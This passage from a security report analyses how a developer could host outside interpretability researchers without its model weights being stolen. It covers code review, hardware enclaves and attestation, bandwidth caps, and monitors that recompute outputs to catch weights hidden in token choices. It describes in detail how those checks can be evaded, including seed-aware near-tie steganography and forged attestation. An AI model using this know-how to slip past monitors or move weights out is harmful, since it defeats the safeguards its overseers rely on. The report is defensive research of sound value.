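AI reviewers could read every submission first and pass only the flagged ones to people. If they wrongly flagged 16% of honest submissions, as in Dong's test, people would still have 160 false alarms a day to examine, which would take 40 hours at 15 minutes each. Seven people could manage that, but they would rarely see a real attack. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if only 1% of projects were corrupt, about 1.6% of their auditors' alarms would be correct. Staff who dismiss about sixty false alarms for every real one may stop looking carefully.

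**Reusable templates** would more reliably reduce how much code people have to read. The host could review one patching program thoroughly and let researchers change only the texts, the layer and the position. If 90% of submissions used a template, people would still have to read the other 100 a day, which would take 25 hours. A template works like a call in a fixed query interface, except that researchers can write templates and propose them to the host. The changeable parts must be plain data that cannot name a function, unlike NeMo's settings, which could.

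Publishing all submitted code would let many more people look for problems, and visitors who expect scrutiny may behave better. But researchers often want to keep an idea private until they have published it, and their code may reveal details of the host's model. The host could publish the code after a delay of, say, six months. That would help it find past theft and improve its reviews, but no one can take back weights that have already leaked.

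**Sampling** is cheap and works best against slow theft. If reviewers read a random 5% of submissions, they need 12.5 hours a day. Suppose they recognise hostile code 90% of the time. Each hostile submission then has a 4.5% chance of discovery, and the chance of discovering at least one in fifty is

1 − (1 − 0.045)^50 ≈ 90%.

If each submission can send out only 20 KB, a thief who has made fifty of them has at most 1 MB, and a four-bit copy of the model is half a million times larger. Sampling is much more effective when the host also limits output. The formula assumes that each review is an independent chance to notice the theft, but a reviewer who doesn't understand a trick the first time may miss it every time.

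The host could also follow OpenSAFELY and review only what leaves. Visitors would revise their code freely in a sandbox, look at the results there and request a release when they wanted to take results away. If each of the 200 visitors made two requests a month, the host would receive about 20 per working day. Two checkers spending 15 minutes each on every request would need a combined 10 hours a day. This workload is manageable, but unreviewed code would run at the host, so the sandbox would have to keep hostile code away from the weights without help from reviewers. A remote visitor's screen is also an output, since software on the visitor's computer can record whatever appears on it.

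### The five experiments with human approval

The table compares two arrangements. In the first, reviewers read every new program before it runs. In the second, they read only the results that leave, and the program is assumed to run in a sandbox with a limit on total output.

| Experiment | Approval before every run | Approval before every release |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Train a linear probe | Yes; one template covers most probes | Yes; software tests the probe and a person reads the description |
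| 2. Patch or steer activations | Planned studies only; exploration is too slow | Yes; a person can read the scores or text |
| 3. Train a sparse autoencoder | Yes, but each change to the training method needs approval | Yes, if the autoencoder stays at the host |
| 4. Search for inputs using gradients | Yes; one approved program can run many searches | Yes; the result is a short text |
| 5. Inspect weight matrices | Yes, one program at a time | Only if a person also approves the code |

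Requiring approval before code runs suits experiments that repeat one program many times. A patching study with 10,000 runs may need only one approval, whereas a researcher who changes the method after every ten runs would need a thousand approvals for the same amount of computing.

Some results are unreadable but too small to matter. A gradient search can produce a string of 20 tokens that looks like gibberish, and a checker can't tell whether it contains a hidden message. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, such a string can carry only about 42 bytes. But the autoencoder is 6.4 GB and no person can check it, so it should stay at the host.

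Weight inspection gains the most from human approval, because researchers no longer have to rely on summaries the host has already built. A reviewer can approve a researcher's new method for a single run on an isolated machine. The reviewer needs to understand the mathematics, because a list of singular values and a list of disguised weights can look alike. For more certainty, a member of the host's staff could write a second program from the researcher's description and compare the two programs' results. Even if the review and the comparison both failed, a 20 KB summary could reveal at most 40,000 of the model's trillion weights at four bits each.

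## Interpretability tools inside a hardware-protected environment

Sandboxes and reviewers do little against someone who controls the machine. On an ordinary server, the administrator or an intruder who has taken over the operating system can read everything in memory, including the weights. A trusted execution environment hides its memory from both. OpenMined ran an agreed evaluation in such an environment in a 2024 trial. In 2026, Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, proposed using one to let outside evaluators study a model's activations.

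### Encrypted memory and attestation

Recent server processors from Intel and AMD can run a whole virtual machine as a trusted execution environment. Each time the environment starts, the chip creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the environment keeps in main memory. The host's operating system can shut the environment down but can't read its data. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs can join the environment, and the processor and the GPU then encrypt what they send each other.

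Before releasing the weights, their owner needs proof that the environment is genuine and runs the expected software. Trask and colleagues describe how attestation provides this proof:

1. As the environment starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes.
2. The environment creates a pair of keys for secure communication and puts the public key in a report along with the hashes.
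3. The processor signs the report, using secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check the signature.
4. The owner checks the signature and compares the hashes with the expected ones. The report must also contain a random number that the owner has just supplied, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.
5. If everything matches, the owner sends data through a connection that only this environment can decrypt.

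*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, describes a design in which the weights stay encrypted in storage and a key service releases the decryption key only to an environment that passes these checks. Someone who copies the stored files can't use them without the key.

A hash is useful only if the owner knows what the hashed software does. The best way to establish this is with a reproducible build, in which anyone can compile the published source code and get an identical file with the same hash. Google's double-blind pilot used a protected operating system whose source code is public, but outsiders cannot reproduce the individual builds because the build process uses private signing keys.

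### Pour Demain's proposal

In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (2026), McCann-Sayles and Verma describe Pour Demain's design and a test of it. They work for Tinfoil, which supplied the protected platform for the test, so they have an interest in a good result. The proposal follows *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025), in which Tlaie and Farrell argued that evaluators need to examine a model's internals to find hidden risks.

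As in OpenMined's trial, the developer supplies the weights, the evaluator supplies the questions and the code that submits them, and both check the attestation report before the model runs. The evaluator receives only the results of the agreed computation and knows that the developer did not substitute a different model.

The design gives the evaluator four functions. The sizes in the table are for the hypothetical one-terabyte model.

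| Function | What the evaluator can do | Data involved |
|---|---|---|
| Activation capture | Record activation vectors at chosen layers | 20 KB per vector |
| Representation steering | Add a chosen vector to the activations | 20 KB sent in, a short text returned |
| Expert-routing analysis | See which parts of the model process each token | About 800 bytes per token |
| Input gradients | See which changes to the input would affect the answer most | 20 KB per token |

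Some models use expert routing, in which a router in each block picks a few of the block's many small networks, called experts, to process each token. If a model has 100 blocks and picks 8 of 256 experts in each, a complete record of its choices takes 800 bytes per token. Researchers can use these records to learn, for example, whether particular experts handle questions about chemistry. The router computes a score for each expert by multiplying the activation vector by a small matrix, so a host that exported both the vectors and the raw scores would reveal that matrix. Exporting only the names of the chosen experts reveals much less.

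Pour Demain's design also restricts and monitors the data that leaves, since an evaluator could ask for millions of activation vectors.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* appears to describe the same architecture. According to the paper, the protected hardware is ready for production, but the part that would give evaluators these functions is a concrete design that still needs to be built and tested.

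### The test with GLM-5.1

Pour Demain tested part of the design on GLM-5.1, an openly available model with about 744 billion parameters, running on eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. Google's later pilot used a single GPU, so Pour Demain's test is much better evidence that a protected environment can hold a frontier-sized model. Eight H200s have about 1.1 TB of memory, just enough for the hypothetical model with a little room for activations. But the weights were public, so the test did not put a real secret at risk.

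The model ran on vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. Pour Demain added vllm-lens, an open-source tool from AISI that records and changes the activation vectors passing between blocks. A user's request lists the layers to record, or gives a vector to add and the layers and token positions where it should be added, according to the tool's documentation (Cooney, *vLLM-lens*). Adding a new kind of intervention requires editing the tool's source code.

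vllm-lens is well suited to a closed model because it needs only numbers from a researcher, whereas NNsight sends the researcher's Python to the server. A host could review vllm-lens once and offer it as a small set of fixed calls, much like the activation calls that researchers debated for Tinker.

The steering call can do more than its name suggests. Suppose a researcher has recorded vector a in one run and vector b at the matching place in another. Adding a − b in the second run gives

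b + (a − b) = a,

which is exactly what patching requires. As with NNsight's logit lens, the host has to protect the last weight matrix, either by forbidding changes after the last block or by returning only a few scores.

*vLLM-Lens* reports that the tool also works with a trillion-parameter model. Testing three lie-detection probes on 371 examples took less than four and a half minutes with the model spread over four machines without hardware protection. But the tool covers only the vectors between blocks, so Pour Demain's test provides no evidence about expert routing or input gradients.

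### Why the tool was slow in protected mode

McCann-Sayles and Verma report that hardware protection typically slows ordinary serving by 5–7%, but that it slowed the model by 33–38% when vllm-lens was attached. They attribute the whole 33–38% range to GLM-5.1, although their table labels only the 33.4% result as GLM-5.1's. The 38.3% result and all the times below apparently come from another model, which they don't name.

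| Set-up | Time without protection | Time with protection | Slowdown | Slowdown for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM with CUDA Graphs | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| vLLM without CUDA Graphs | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | – |
| vLLM without CUDA Graphs, plus vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

A CUDA Graph is a recording of a sequence of GPU operations, called kernels. Producing one token takes hundreds of kernels, and the main processor normally has to start each one separately. To save time, vLLM records the sequence once and replays it with a single instruction per token. The hooks that vllm-lens uses to copy activations are Python code that runs on the main processor, so a replay, which runs entirely on the GPU, would skip them. vllm-lens therefore turns off CUDA Graphs and uses eager mode, in which the main processor starts every kernel separately.

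Hardware protection slows each of those instructions because the processor has to send it through an encrypted channel, but the GPU's own calculations run at nearly full speed. Eager mode causes most of the slowdown. The middle row of the table shows a 33.1% slowdown from switching off CUDA Graphs without attaching vllm-lens.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the same effect on newer B200 GPUs. Starting a kernel took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. They then timed a program that imitates one step of a language model and starts about 181 kernels. In eager mode, protection increased its running time from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. The slower starts account for about 2.2 of the 3.7 milliseconds added. When the whole step was recorded in a graph, protection added only 4%. In well-configured serving,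 they found an overhead of 1–3%.

Losing CUDA Graphs slows a researcher's work more than the hardware protection does. In Tinfoil's table, a job that takes one hour in ordinary serving would take about three and a half hours with vllm-lens alone, and nearly five hours with vllm-lens and hardware protection. The slowdown from losing CUDA Graphs is probably smaller in large batches, because each instruction then processes many texts at once. The tool's developers found it only about 20% slower than plain vLLM when they generated 1,000 answers with a smaller model on a single GPU.

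The slowdown may also be avoidable. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest recording most of the model and leaving only the layers with hooks in eager mode. *Language Model Security Modules* (2026) describes a system that keeps even those layers in the recording. The system copies activations with ordinary GPU kernels that write to a fixed place in memory, so each replay repeats the copying. A host could record copy operations between all 100 blocks of the hypothetical model, which would take 2 MB per token, and let each researcher choose which activations to keep.

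Protection also hinders researchers who write their own GPU kernels. Asad and Grunseid report that NVIDIA disables kernel profiling and restricts fine-grained timers in protected mode, because both could leak information. Researchers would have to measure and improve their kernels on an unprotected machine with an open model.

### Code admitted to the environment

A trusted execution environment protects its contents from the machine's operator, but not from the code running inside it. A visitor's program that runs in the same environment as the weights can read them just as it could on an ordinary server. Trask and colleagues warn that untrusted code inside an environment might copy out all of another party's data. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, notes in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the hardware does nothing to protect a badly configured or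 vulnerable application either.

Attestation doesn't stop a visitor's code from copying the weights, because it identifies a program without checking what the program does. A host could approve the hash of each visitor's program, but someone would then have to read every revision. The host could instead attest a general program that runs any Python script, but the hash would be the same whether the script trained a probe or copied the weights.

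Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design that avoids the risk from visitors' code by running only code that people have specified in advance, audited and signed. The program uses the weights only to answer queries, and it can stay the same for a wide range of models. Their paper explicitly excludes interpretability research from its scope. Visiting researchers who write new experiments every day would need to run code that has not gone through this approval process, which the design does not allow.

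Visitor code that runs beside the weights in a hardware-protected environment still needs a sandbox inside that environment and a limit on total output. The sandbox has to separate the visitor's process from the model's process, and a flaw in the operating-system kernel they share would expose the weights. Encrypting the machine's memory would not prevent this, because the stolen data would not have to pass through the machine's operator.

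### One environment or two

The host can keep the model and the visitor's code from sharing a kernel by running them in separate environments. The model's environment would hold the weights and the host's own code, including a tool such as vllm-lens. The visitor's environment would hold the research code and might have its own GPU. Each environment would check the other's attestation report, and they would exchange only activations, steering vectors and other permitted values.

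| | One environment for both | Two environments |
|---|---|---|
| What protects the weights from the visitor's code | A sandbox inside the environment | Hardware separation and a review of permitted requests |
| What needs approval | Each new program, unless the host relies on the sandbox | The model's environment, whenever the host changes it |
| Interventions | Anywhere in the model | Only at points the host offers |
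| Custom attention kernels | Possible | Only if the host installs them |
| Direct access to weight matrices | Possible | None |

The hardware adds memory encryption to an ordinary pair of virtual machines. If hostile code broke out of the visitor's environment and reached the rest of the machine, the model's main memory would still be encrypted. A host that owns its machines can therefore benefit from this protection even if it trusts all its administrators.

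Encryption would not slow the exchange much. Asad and Grunseid measured transfers of about 10 GB per second between the processor and a protected GPU. At that speed, the 10 TB of activations for the sparse autoencoder would take about 17 minutes to leave one GPU. Setting up the encryption for a single 20 KB vector takes 3 to 6 microseconds.

Two environments also give visitors some privacy, because the host can't read their code or test questions. But this also prevents the host from reviewing the code and results. The host can still count the encrypted bytes that leave, because it controls the network outside the environment. To check their contents, it would need a separate export program that both sides have inspected.

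An attacker could still use requests to break into the model's environment. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a mistake in the code that reads incoming data could let the attacker run programs inside the environment or extract its memory. The host should therefore keep this code small and accept vectors only as plain numbers of a fixed length.

### Gaps in attestation

ANSSI recommends protected virtual machines on current hardware as an extra layer of defence, but considers them insufficient against a targeted attack by a hostile administrator. It found no cloud service that let customers verify everything running in a protected virtual machine, because the cloud company usually supplies the first software to start and often does not let customers review it. At the time of the assessment, no profile under Common Criteria, the international security certification scheme, covered this kind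 of remote execution.

ANSSI says users who worry about their cloud provider should switch to one they trust or use dedicated machines in a controlled place. A frontier developer can do this more easily than most organisations because it can host visitors on machines it already controls. It could also write the starting software itself and publish it for visitors to check.

Old versions of the protected program create another risk. After the host replaces a flawed version, that version is still genuine and can still produce a valid report. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could restart it and use it to decrypt the weights, unless the key service has stopped accepting its hash. A research host that often adds functions would accumulate many old versions, and it should remove each one from the list of accepted hashes as soon as a new version replaces it.

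The key service itself needs protection, because someone who takes over an administrator's cloud account might change the rules and release the key to an unprotected machine. For the highest security levels, Pattern Labs and Anthropic follow RAND in keeping the key inside a protected environment from the moment it is created. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the chief executive of Pattern Labs also co-wrote RAND's report.

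### Physical attacks

Chip makers don't promise protection from an attacker who can open the machine. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) carried out such an attack with equipment costing less than $1,000. They observed the traffic to a server's memory and extracted the secret keys that sign attestation reports. They could then forge a report for an Intel processor and pass NVIDIA's attestation check while running a program with no hardware protection. The Hacker News (2025) reported the attack in October 2025, within weeks of similar ones.

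The attacked machines had all current updates. Intel has indicated that a software update can't correct the underlying weakness in existing processors, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) calls it unrealistic to wait for a thorough hardware fix. Both papers treat physical security as an important part of the defence, because an attacker needs to install a device in the machine, which is much harder in a guarded data centre.

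For a host with guarded machines, the main danger is an insider with access to the machine room. Visiting researchers don't need that access, even if they work on site. The danger is greater if the developer sends its weights to a university or a neutral organisation, as in the network of hosts that Bau proposed for NDIF. The developer would then rely on attestation reports to know where its weights had gone, and a forged report could lead it to send them to an unprotected machine. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting reports only from specific processors known to be in secure places. The developer could register each processor before delivery and inspect the site.

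Guards can't stop every attack on attestation, because some use only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes one such attack, which extracted a root secret from an older generation of AMD server processors. The host should therefore be ready to stop trusting a whole generation of chips at short notice. Doing so could close a research service until replacements arrive.

### The five experiments in protected environments

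The table compares Pour Demain's four functions with a more flexible arrangement in which visitors can run any code in a second environment. Both assume a limit on exported data.

| Experiment | Pour Demain's four functions | Visitor's code in a second environment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Train a linear probe | Yes, if the host adds a training program or lets some activations leave | Yes; only the finished probe leaves |
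| 2. Patch or steer activations | Yes, between blocks | Yes, between blocks |
| 3. Train a sparse autoencoder | No; activation capture provides only the training data | Yes, on a separate GPU; the finished autoencoder stays at the host |
| 4. Search for inputs using gradients | Yes, once someone has built the gradient function | Yes, with the same function |
| 5. Inspect weight matrices | No | No |

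The sparse autoencoder benefits most from the second environment. Researchers could change the training method as often as they liked, write custom kernels and keep the 10 TB of activations beside the model without asking the host to approve their code. Training on several GPUs would be slower than without protection, because the GPUs have to encrypt the data they send each other. Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of 10–13% when training language models on eight GPUs.

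Patching needs no pauses if the researcher sends the replacement vectors in advance, but it would run more slowly until someone adapts vllm-lens to CUDA Graphs.

Inspecting the weights would still require approved code, which the host could run inside the model's environment. Attestation would help the researcher more than the host here. If the attestation report included hashes of both the program and the weights, the researcher could check that the host had run the approved program, unchanged, on the model it claimed to have used.

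## Limits on outgoing data and a ban on unsigned code

Encrypted memory does not stop a visitor's program from writing weights into its results. Sandboxes have flaws and reviewers miss things, so most of the designs above also need a limit on how much data can leave. Anthropic announced such a limit for its systems in May 2025. A draft security standard from March 2026 adds a rule that no program may run beside the weights until someone has tested and signed it.

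### Anthropic's bandwidth controls

Anthropic introduced its limit on outgoing bandwidth with Claude Opus 4, as one of more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at skilled attackers who don't work for a state. Many of the controls are familiar from other security-conscious organisations, such as requiring two people to authorise access to the weights and allowing only approved programs on staff computers. The bandwidth limit is more unusual, and it works because the weights are much larger than the text a model sends out.

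The hypothetical one-terabyte model contains 8 × 10¹² bits. Over a connection that carries 1 megabit per second, sending it takes

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 8 million seconds,

or about 93 days. The same connection can carry about 31,000 tokens of text per second at four bytes each. Shared among 200 researchers, that is about 150 tokens per second for each of them, far more than anyone can read. A copy of the model a tenth of the size would take only about nine days to send. Since Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, shrank a small model sixteenfold with little loss of accuracy, a host has to set the cap against the smallest copy that would still be useful to a thief.

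The limit also makes a theft easier to notice, because the thief has to use an unusual share of a narrow connection for a long time. Anthropic's systems can block traffic that looks like this. The company expected to lower the limits over time, until even an attacker who had taken over much of its network would struggle to finish before someone noticed. It also reported that setting the limits had the side benefit of forcing it to find out what data was leaving its systems.

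Anthropic called these controls preliminary. It did not give the rate, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. Its clusters block outgoing traffic by default, which restricts where data can go but not how much can leave through a permitted connection.

A company with millions of customers can't set the limit very low, because it has to leave room for the answers sent to them. Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, suggests compressing the answers with the help of a weaker model whose theft would matter little. The host runs the weaker model on both sides of the boundary and sends only what it fails to predict. A token that the weaker model gave probability p then takes about −log₂ p bits to send. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 normally takes about 17 bits, but it takes only one if the weaker model gave it a 50% probability, and about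 0.1 at 93%. Greenblatt, who is not a security specialist, estimated a chance of about 25% that upload limits could cheaply stop every theft short of a physical break-in, and about 60% that they would at least be a useful line of defence.

Limiting outgoing data is easier for a research facility, because it can run the visitors' copy of the model on machines that serve no customers and set the limit for research results alone.

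### One budget for all visitors

Suppose the host gives each of 200 visitors a quota of 5 GB a month. A thief with one account would need more than eight years to export a 500 GB four-bit copy of the hypothetical model. All 200 accounts together could export 1 TB a month, which is enough for the entire uncompressed model. They could export a copy a tenth of that size in three days.

Even if the visitors aren't conspiring, a compromised package that they all install can hide a different two-hundredth of the model in each visitor's results.

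The host should therefore start from the total and work back to the quota. If the smallest useful copy has size S, there are N visitors, and a theft must take at least time T, each visitor can export at most

q = S ÷ (N × T).

If the smallest copy of the weights is 100 GB, there are 200 visitors and the target is two years, q is about 21 MB a month. That is enough for about 1,000 linear probes or several million words of text, but a sparse autoencoder is 300 times larger.

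Equal quotas leave most of the budget unused, because few visitors will use their full share every month. The host could instead let everyone draw on a shared 4 GB a month and ask people to justify large exports. This gives researchers more freedom, but one careless visitor could use up everyone's allowance for the month. Even the full 4 GB would be too little to export one 6.4 GB autoencoder.

### Recomputing answers to find hidden data

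A cap on outgoing data limits how much leaves but not what it contains. An attacker who controls the model's server can hide weights in ordinary answers, a technique called steganography. At each step, the model gives every token a probability and the server picks one at random. If "big" and "large" are about equally likely, the attacker can pick "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1 without the reader noticing.

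Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose to catch this through inference verification, which means recomputing the answers. A computer's random choices come from a formula that starts from a number called the seed. An honest server given the same model, prompt and seed should therefore make the same choices again. The check has four steps:

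1. The host logs each prompt and answer, along with the seed.
2. A separate, trusted server picks some of the logged answers at random.
3. That server runs its own copy of the model over the prompt and the answer, and works out which token the seed should have produced at each position.
4. It flags tokens that differ from the expected ones.

Checking an answer takes less server time than writing it, because the trusted server already has the whole text and can process every position at once, while the original server had to produce one token at a time.

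Honest servers' outputs don't always match, because GPUs may add the same numbers in a different order. This changes the rounding and sometimes changes which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. The verifier has to accept either token in such cases, so an attacker can send data through the choice between them. If the verifier would accept k different tokens at some position, the attacker can send at most log₂ k bits there, which is zero bits when k is 1 and one bit when k is 2.

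Rinberg and colleagues added up the room for hidden data in answers from four open models. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters, verification left an attacker less than 0.5% of the text's capacity to carry data, with a false-positive rate below 1%. If a server sent out 1 TB of text a day, stealing a 1 TB model through it would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The capacity figure is an upper limit for any method of hiding data in the tokens. It assumes that the attacker doesn't control the trusted server or the log, doesn't know which answers the server will check, and doesn't signal in other ways, such as through the timing of messages.

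### Combining evidence from many answers

A patient attacker may leave too little evidence in any single answer to be detected, so Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr built a monitor that accumulates evidence over time (*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, 2026). Warr works at Anthropic and was also an author of the 2025 paper.

They first measured how often honest answers contain a mismatch that is not a near-tie. Call this rate q. The monitor starts with a score of 1 and, after each answer, multiplies it by

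1 + λ(A − q),

where A is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. The monitor chooses λ, the size of its bet, from earlier answers only. With q at 10% and λ at 5, a mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5 and a clean answer halves it. On honest traffic these effects balance, because 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1. A score that starts at 1 and does not grow on average has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200, and that is where the monitor raises the alarm. The full version averages seven scores, each with its own definition of a near-tie. Including possible errors in measuring q, the chance of any false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs.

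The team tested two attackers. The first didn't know the seed, so couldn't tell which mismatches would look innocent. The second knew the seed and hid data only in near-ties. The table shows the second attacker's results at the highest rate tested on each model.

| Model | Attacker without the seed: median answers before the alarm | Attacker with the seed: hidden bits per token | Attacker with the seed: share of runs caught within 250 answers |
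|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 0.047 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0.030 | 0% |

The monitor caught the first attacker in every run and never raised a false alarm. For comparison, the team tried a simple alarm that used the 2025 classification of tokens and went off at the first token in the most suspicious class. This alarm went off in at least 98% of honest runs and never caught the attacker without the seed. Rinberg and colleagues had left open how a host should turn suspicious tokens into alarms, and these results show that this step is difficult.

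The attacker who escaped on Qwen3-30B-A3B would still steal weights very slowly. At 0.03 bits per token, a four-bit copy of the hypothetical model would take about 130 trillion tokens. If each of 200 visitors had the model write a million tokens a day, that would take about 1,800 years. A 256-bit encryption key, however, would take only about 8,400 tokens, and Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not protect such small secrets.

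A research host would also find it harder to meet the conditions for the monitor's guarantee. The guarantee requires prompts that resemble the ones used to measure q, and a researcher who feeds the model gibberish from a gradient search may produce more near-ties than ordinary conversations do. Both attacks also relied on a receiver who could see the probabilities of the most likely tokens, and many visiting researchers would have that access.

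### Recomputing activations

A host can also recompute activations. Rinberg and colleagues mention two existing methods that compare short fingerprints of activations from an original run and a repeat. One of them, Activation-DiFR, can detect from as few as two tokens that a server has secretly used a compressed model. These methods detect a change in the model, which is a different task from finding data hidden in exported numbers.

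However, an activation vector has far more room for hidden data than a token. The following estimate applies the 2025 argument to the hypothetical model and does not come from an experiment. Suppose rounding differences between honest runs force the verifier to ignore the last bit of each number. A vector of 10,000 numbers could then hide 10,000 bits, hundreds of thousands of times as many as the tested attacks hid in a token. The million vectors for a linear probe could carry 1.25 GB of hidden data, and the 500 million vectors for a sparse autoencoder could carry 625 GB, more than a four-bit copy of the whole model.

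The host could close this gap by exporting the trusted server's recomputed vectors and discarding the originals. It would have to recompute everything it exports, not just a sample, which would double the computation needed for an export.

Verification also has a more basic limit when visitors supply the program, because recomputing the results shows only that the server ran the program correctly. If the program copies weights into its results, a correct rerun will produce the same results and the check will pass. The method therefore suits fixed calls, such as recording the vectors between two blocks, but does little to control arbitrary research code.

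### The SL5 draft standard

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues would keep arbitrary code away from the weights. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants AI companies to be able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029. The standard is meant to defend against attackers comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's support.

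The draft places the model on a network with no outside connections. Inside that network are weight enclaves, which are groups of machines with stricter rules. These are different from the protected area of a processor that engineers also call an enclave. Each weight enclave stays within one building. The draft requires any work that needs direct access to the weights, such as interpretability, training and fine-tuning, to happen inside a weight enclave.

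Only tested and signed programs may run in a weight enclave. Once a program has passed its tests, someone with a secret key signs its hash. The machines use the matching public key to check each signature, and they block any program that fails the check, including an edited version of an approved one. The rule also covers compiled GPU kernels, so a researcher who lets PyTorch generate kernels automatically would need a signature for each one.

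The draft also prohibits interactive coding in the enclave. In an interactive session, a researcher types a few lines, looks at the result and decides what to type next. This would undermine the signatures, because the machine would check the program that accepts the lines but not the lines.

A signed program can still be harmful, and approved kernels can leak weights through a composition attack. Thiergart and colleagues therefore add a hardware-enforced cap on outgoing bandwidth, so an intruder who has taken over the enclave's software can't raise it. Data too large for the capped connection has to leave on encrypted storage devices under guard.

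Visitors would notice the physical rules first. People can use the network only from hardened rooms without wireless devices, so nobody could take part from a university office. Anyone without the highest clearance needs a constant escort, and at least two cleared people have to be present. If one escort can watch four visitors, 200 visitors working at the same time would need 50 cleared escorts.

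### Testing the assumption behind the cap

Thiergart and colleagues state that the cap depends on the model being substantially larger than the outputs that need to leave. If it isn't, they write, the host needs other controls. The table shows whether the assumption holds for the hypothetical model.

| What leaves | Size | Share of the 1 TB model | Time at 1 megabit per second | Total if 200 visitors each export one |
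|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data for a linear probe | 20 GB | 2% | 44 hours | 4 TB |
| Training data for a sparse autoencoder | 10 TB | 1,000% | 2.5 years | 2,000 TB |
| Trained linear probe | 20 KB | 0.000002% | 0.2 seconds | 4 MB |
| Trained sparse autoencoder | 6.4 GB | 0.64% | 14 hours | 1.3 TB |

The assumption clearly fails for the autoencoder's training data. For the probe's training data, it holds for one visitor but not for 200. It easily holds for trained probes, since 200 visitors each exporting ten a day for a year would send out about 15 GB, or 1.5% of the model's size. A trained autoencoder is small compared with the model, but sixteen of them are as large as a copy of the model compressed tenfold. Exporting only trained results therefore makes the assumption hold for probes but not for autoencoders.

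The draft recommends moving work that needs a lot of data into the enclave, or reducing results before they leave. This creates a dilemma for anyone who wants to train autoencoders in new ways. Researchers can run new code freely outside the enclave but can't get enough activations there, and if they move inside to get them, every change to the code needs testing and a signature.

A host could get around this by adapting Greenblatt's idea of giving approved researchers their own zone beside the machines that hold the weights. The zone would receive activations over a fast link, and visitors could run unsigned code there on separate GPUs, with a strict cap on all data leaving the zone. But a link that can carry 10 TB of activations can also carry the weights, so if an intruder took over the model's server, only the outer cap would limit their theft. This layout would break the draft's rule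 of a cap at the edge of the enclave itself, although a host aiming for a lower security level might accept it.

### Secrets too small for a cap

A limit on outgoing data cannot protect a secret that fits in a sentence. For example, "The model has 100 blocks and sends each token to 8 of 256 experts" is fewer than 100 characters long and takes less than a thousandth of a second to send over a connection of 1 megabit per second.

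A second RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), examines such secrets. It defines algorithmic insights as the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. These can be very valuable. Thanks to better algorithms, the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A company can keep weights on a few guarded machines, but insights are also in documents, messages and people's heads, so they can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The study lists 44 ways to steal them, and the experts it consulted considered methods that rely on people highly feasible for attackers at every level of skill.

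Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation as the main defence, which means giving each person only the knowledge they need. A research host can apply this by letting visitors work between blocks without showing them what the blocks contain. But the host can't hide everything, since one activation vector reveals the model's width, and a good interpretability study may uncover a design trick the developer wanted to keep secret.

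At the highest levels, the study describes restrictions on researchers' travel and communication, which are hard to reconcile with a programme whose visitors come to publish. However, the study allows a company to protect its weights more strictly than its insights. A host could decide in advance which facts about the architecture it is willing to let leak, keep other secrets such as encryption keys off the research machines, and use the cap on outgoing data only to protect the weights.

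### Status of the draft and the objection about productivity

The draft is version 0.1 and is voluntary. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and special hardware. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though the task force notes that they may not endorse all of it. NIST, the American government's standards agency, has since released a first draft of its own recommendations for AI data centres, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

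The usual objection to security this strict is that it would slow research so much that companies would never adopt it, or would adopt only a weak version. It would slow interpretability research especially, because every small change to a program would have to wait for testing and a signature, much as it would for human review.

Thiergart and colleagues reply that most code doesn't need to run beside the weights. Outside the weight enclaves, researchers on the same network can prototype rapidly in confined environments with few privileges, using code that has not passed the full human review. Less sensitive models can also run there. A researcher could develop a method on one of these models and take only the finished program to the enclave for signing.

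This is a good solution for methods that work the same way on small and large models, but it is weaker when the behaviour under study appears only in the strongest model, because the researcher has nothing suitable to explore outside the enclave. The draft does not set a figure for the bandwidth cap. It also lists as an open question whether techniques that guard against harmful combinations of approved operations are feasible for interpretability work.

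A visiting programme can adopt only some of these measures. A host aiming for RAND's third level, for example, could install a hardware cap on outgoing data without building the hardened rooms or banning interactive coding.

### The five experiments under a cap and under the SL5 draft

In the first arrangement below, visitors can run any code, even in the model's own process, and share a cap of 4 GB of outgoing data a month. The second follows the SL5 draft and has the same cap.

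| Experiment | Output cap, any code | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
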